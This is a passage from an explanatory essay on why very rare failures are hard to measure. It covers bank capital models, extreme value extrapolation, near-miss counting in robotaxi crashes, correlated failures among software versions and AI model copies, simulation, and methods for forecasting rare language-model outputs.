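where PD is the average default probability, ρ measures how closely borrowers' fortunes move together, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a PD of 1%, the formula gives a worst-case default rate of about 8% if ρ is 0.1 and about 15% if it is 0.2. The loss that the bank has to cover nearly doubles, although the average default rate is the same. A decade of records contains only one or two recessions from which to estimate ρ.

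The Basel Committee decided in December 2017 to withdraw internal models for operational risk and restrict them for credit risk. For example, banks could no longer use the most flexible method for loans to large companies and other banks. The Committee said that internal models were too complex, that their results were hard to compare across banks, and that some types of loan could not be modelled robustly. It also said that operational risk capital had been too small to cover some banks' losses in the financial crisis, and that losses from causes such as misconduct were difficult to model.

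The American proposal of March 2026 would go further and remove internal models from credit risk capital as well. Large American banks now calculate their requirements under two frameworks, one standardised and one based on their own models, and must meet the stricter result. The proposal would leave only one framework, in which operational risk capital depends on the bank's volume of business. The OCC says the whole package aims to reflect risk better, reduce complexity, make requirements more consistent and help supervisors and markets judge banks' capital. The summary in the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule* is similar.

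These official reasons are mostly about complexity and inconsistency, but both problems are more serious when outcomes can't be used to settle a dispute. If two banks calculate very different 99.9% losses for the same loans, nobody will be able to tell from the loss record within a working lifetime which is right. A fixed formula is no easier to test at that level, but it prevents the bank from choosing the assumptions.

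### Extrapolating from smaller losses

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate rare losses from more common ones. For a wide range of distributions, losses beyond a high threshold u approximately follow

P(L > x) = P(L > u) × [1 + ξ × (x − u)/β]^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale of the excess losses and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. A statistician estimates both from the losses beyond the threshold and then uses the formula for losses larger than any in the record.

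Suppose the bank with a 99% VaR of $2.0 million uses that figure as the threshold and finds that β is $0.6 million. This is the loss it should exceed on one day in 100,000:

| Tail parameter ξ | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | $6.1 million |
| 0.2 | $10.9 million |
| 0.4 | $24.3 million |

Ten years of data contain about 25 losses beyond the threshold. If ξ is 0.2, an estimate of it from 25 losses has a standard error of about 0.24, which is too large to distinguish the three rows of the table. The formula's result could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

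The extrapolation also assumes that ordinary bad days and catastrophes have the same kind of cause. This is plausible for many market losses, but it fails for the earlier contract that costs the bank $10 million if shares crash, because the bank can't infer that loss from smaller ones. The assumption holds even less well for software. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually fails because of a specific, unexpected combination of events rather than because some measurable stress has become too high. A program can handle a million slightly unusual inputs correctly and then fail completely on one that looks no different.

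### Counting near misses

A tester can also count less serious events that happen more often. American drivers have about 71 reported injuries for every death. If driverless cars had the same ratio, a tester could estimate their death rate from their injury rate over far fewer miles.

Waymo's own figures show why it is risky to infer the rate of serious events from the rate of more common ones. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers but 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Someone who assumed an 82% reduction in both would have overestimated the number of serious crashes more than threefold. The same assumption could have led to an underestimate, which would have been more dangerous.

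The ratio can change because driverless cars make different mistakes from human drivers. Understanding AI examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag opened. In 48 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo. When a Waymo did contribute to a crash, it had usually been too cautious, often by stopping in a bad place. In October 2025, one stopped in a freeway lane just after an entrance ramp. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two passengers complained of back pain. Human drivers seldom stop there, so we can learn little from their accident statistics about how often such a crash would kill someone.

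Near misses are most useful when engineers understand how they can lead to the disaster. A reactor's cooling pump failing to start is a step on a known path to an accident, and engineers can estimate the probability of the remaining steps separately. Counting near misses doesn't reveal a path they haven't thought of.

### Many copies of one system

AI companies can run thousands of copies of a system at once, which seems to let them collect trials quickly. If 10,000 copies of an AI agent each work for 100 days without a serious failure, they have worked a million days in total, and by the rule of three the failure rate is below three in a million per copy per day.

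That calculation assumes the copies fail independently. Copies of one AI model have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so a situation that makes one fail will probably make the others fail too. If serious failures come from conditions that reach every copy on the same day, such as a faulty update or a misleading news story, the company has seen only 100 independent trials, one per day. The limit is then 3% a day, and each failure would involve all 10,000 copies.

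Most cases lie between these extremes. If m copies work side by side and any two have a correlation of ρ between their failures on the same day, n pooled trials are worth roughly

n/[1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. With 10,000 copies and a correlation of only 0.01, a million trials are worth about 9,900.

Pooling works well for failures that depend on local circumstances, such as a cyclist appearing from behind a van, because miles driven on different streets and days are separate trials. Pooled miles provide much less evidence about faults that all the cars share. In February 2026, the Chinese company Apollo Go announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver. At the beginning of April, its service in Wuhan appeared to shut down suddenly, and cars stopped all over the city, some of them on freeways. According to Understanding AI, several crashes seem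 to have resulted.

### Testing the parts

Engineers often calculate the reliability of a system from the reliability of its parts. Suppose three versions of a program vote on each decision, so that the system fails only if at least two of them are wrong. If each version is wrong on one input in a million and the errors are independent, the system fails on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at one input a second, the probability of failure is about one in 100 million per hour. Engineers could establish each version's error rate with a few million tests and calculate the system's failure rate from those results.

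Multiplying the versions' failure probabilities is valid only if the versions fail independently, and independence is as hard to test as the reliability of the whole system. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. Independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true figure were once in ten million hours, 100 years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

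The evidence is against independent failures. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of a program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams share nothing, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version gets 10% of those wrong and all the others right. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on one input in a million, but here they both fail on one in 10,000.

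A second copy of the same AI model is therefore a weak check on the first, and a different model may not be much better. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that, on one set of test questions, when two language models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A backup that works on another principle, like the thermostat in the cooling example, shares fewer errors with the system it protects.

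### Simulated trials

A simulator can produce a billion trials overnight. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster computers have made very long software tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the test equipment can be trusted and whether the program that checks the results can detect a failure.

Even a small doubt about whether a simulator includes every hazard can outweigh any number of simulated trials. A 1% chance that it omits a hazard that would cause a failure every 10,000 hours adds one in a million to the expected hourly failure rate. A billion simulated hours without a failure would not reduce this, because the hazard isn't in the simulator.

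Using simulation to test an AI's world model can be circular, because the world model is itself a simulator. Running the AI in it millions of times shows only how the AI would behave if the model were right. A separately written simulator is a better test, though it may omit the same hazards.

### Rare outputs of language models

With a language model, unlike a market, a tester can often calculate the probability of a particular output without waiting for it to occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) measured how likely a model was to give a harmful response to each query in a sample. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the sample grew. The paper extrapolated that trend with extreme value theory to forecast the risk for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as it had tested.

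Another method is importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects for having searched. Suppose an output occurs on one ordinary input in a million. The tester finds a way of choosing inputs that produces it once in 100 tries, using inputs that are 10,000 times as common in the test as in ordinary use. If 10,000 tries produce the output 100 times, each occurrence counts as only 1/10,000, and the estimate is

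100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000 = one in a million.

Random sampling would need about 100 million inputs for the same precision. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested importance sampling on small language models and found that it beat both random sampling and a method that extrapolates from the model's internal calculations.

These methods improve on counting, but they require the tester to know which inputs the model will receive. Jones and colleagues assume that future queries resemble the test queries, which is doubtful if users are looking for ways to get harmful answers. Importance sampling needs a precise description of ordinary inputs, and its estimate is too low if the search misses one of the ways to produce the output. Both methods also require the tester to define the bad output in advance, which is easier for a single harmful answer than for a long series of actions whose effects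 depend on the outside world.

### When the first exception is the disaster

A bank can learn from exceptions because it survives them. A loss of $2.1 million against a VaR of $2.0 million is a warning, and the bank in the earlier example can absorb it with its $19 million of capital. If the first exception destroys the bank, the supervisor learns too late that the model was wrong.

Until a disaster happens, the record gives almost no warning that a model understates the risk. Suppose a model puts the chance of a disaster at one in 10,000 a year and the true chance is one in 100. Ten years without a disaster would have a probability of about 99.9% under the model and about 90% under the true chance. An e-process that bets on more exceptions than the model predicts is no better, because the tester's wealth can only fall until an exception occurs.

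Operators can sometimes make the first failure less harmful. Littlewood and Strigini suggest openly accepting a less strict requirement for some systems when they first enter service, as a political decision about acceptable risk, instead of claiming more than the evidence supports. An operator can also start with a few copies, limit what they can do and keep an independent backup ready, so that an early failure does little harm but still provides information. Starting small doesn't help with failures that appear only at full scale. Ten robotaxis stopping at once are a nuisance, but a small trial may never show what happens when every robotaxi in a city stops at once.
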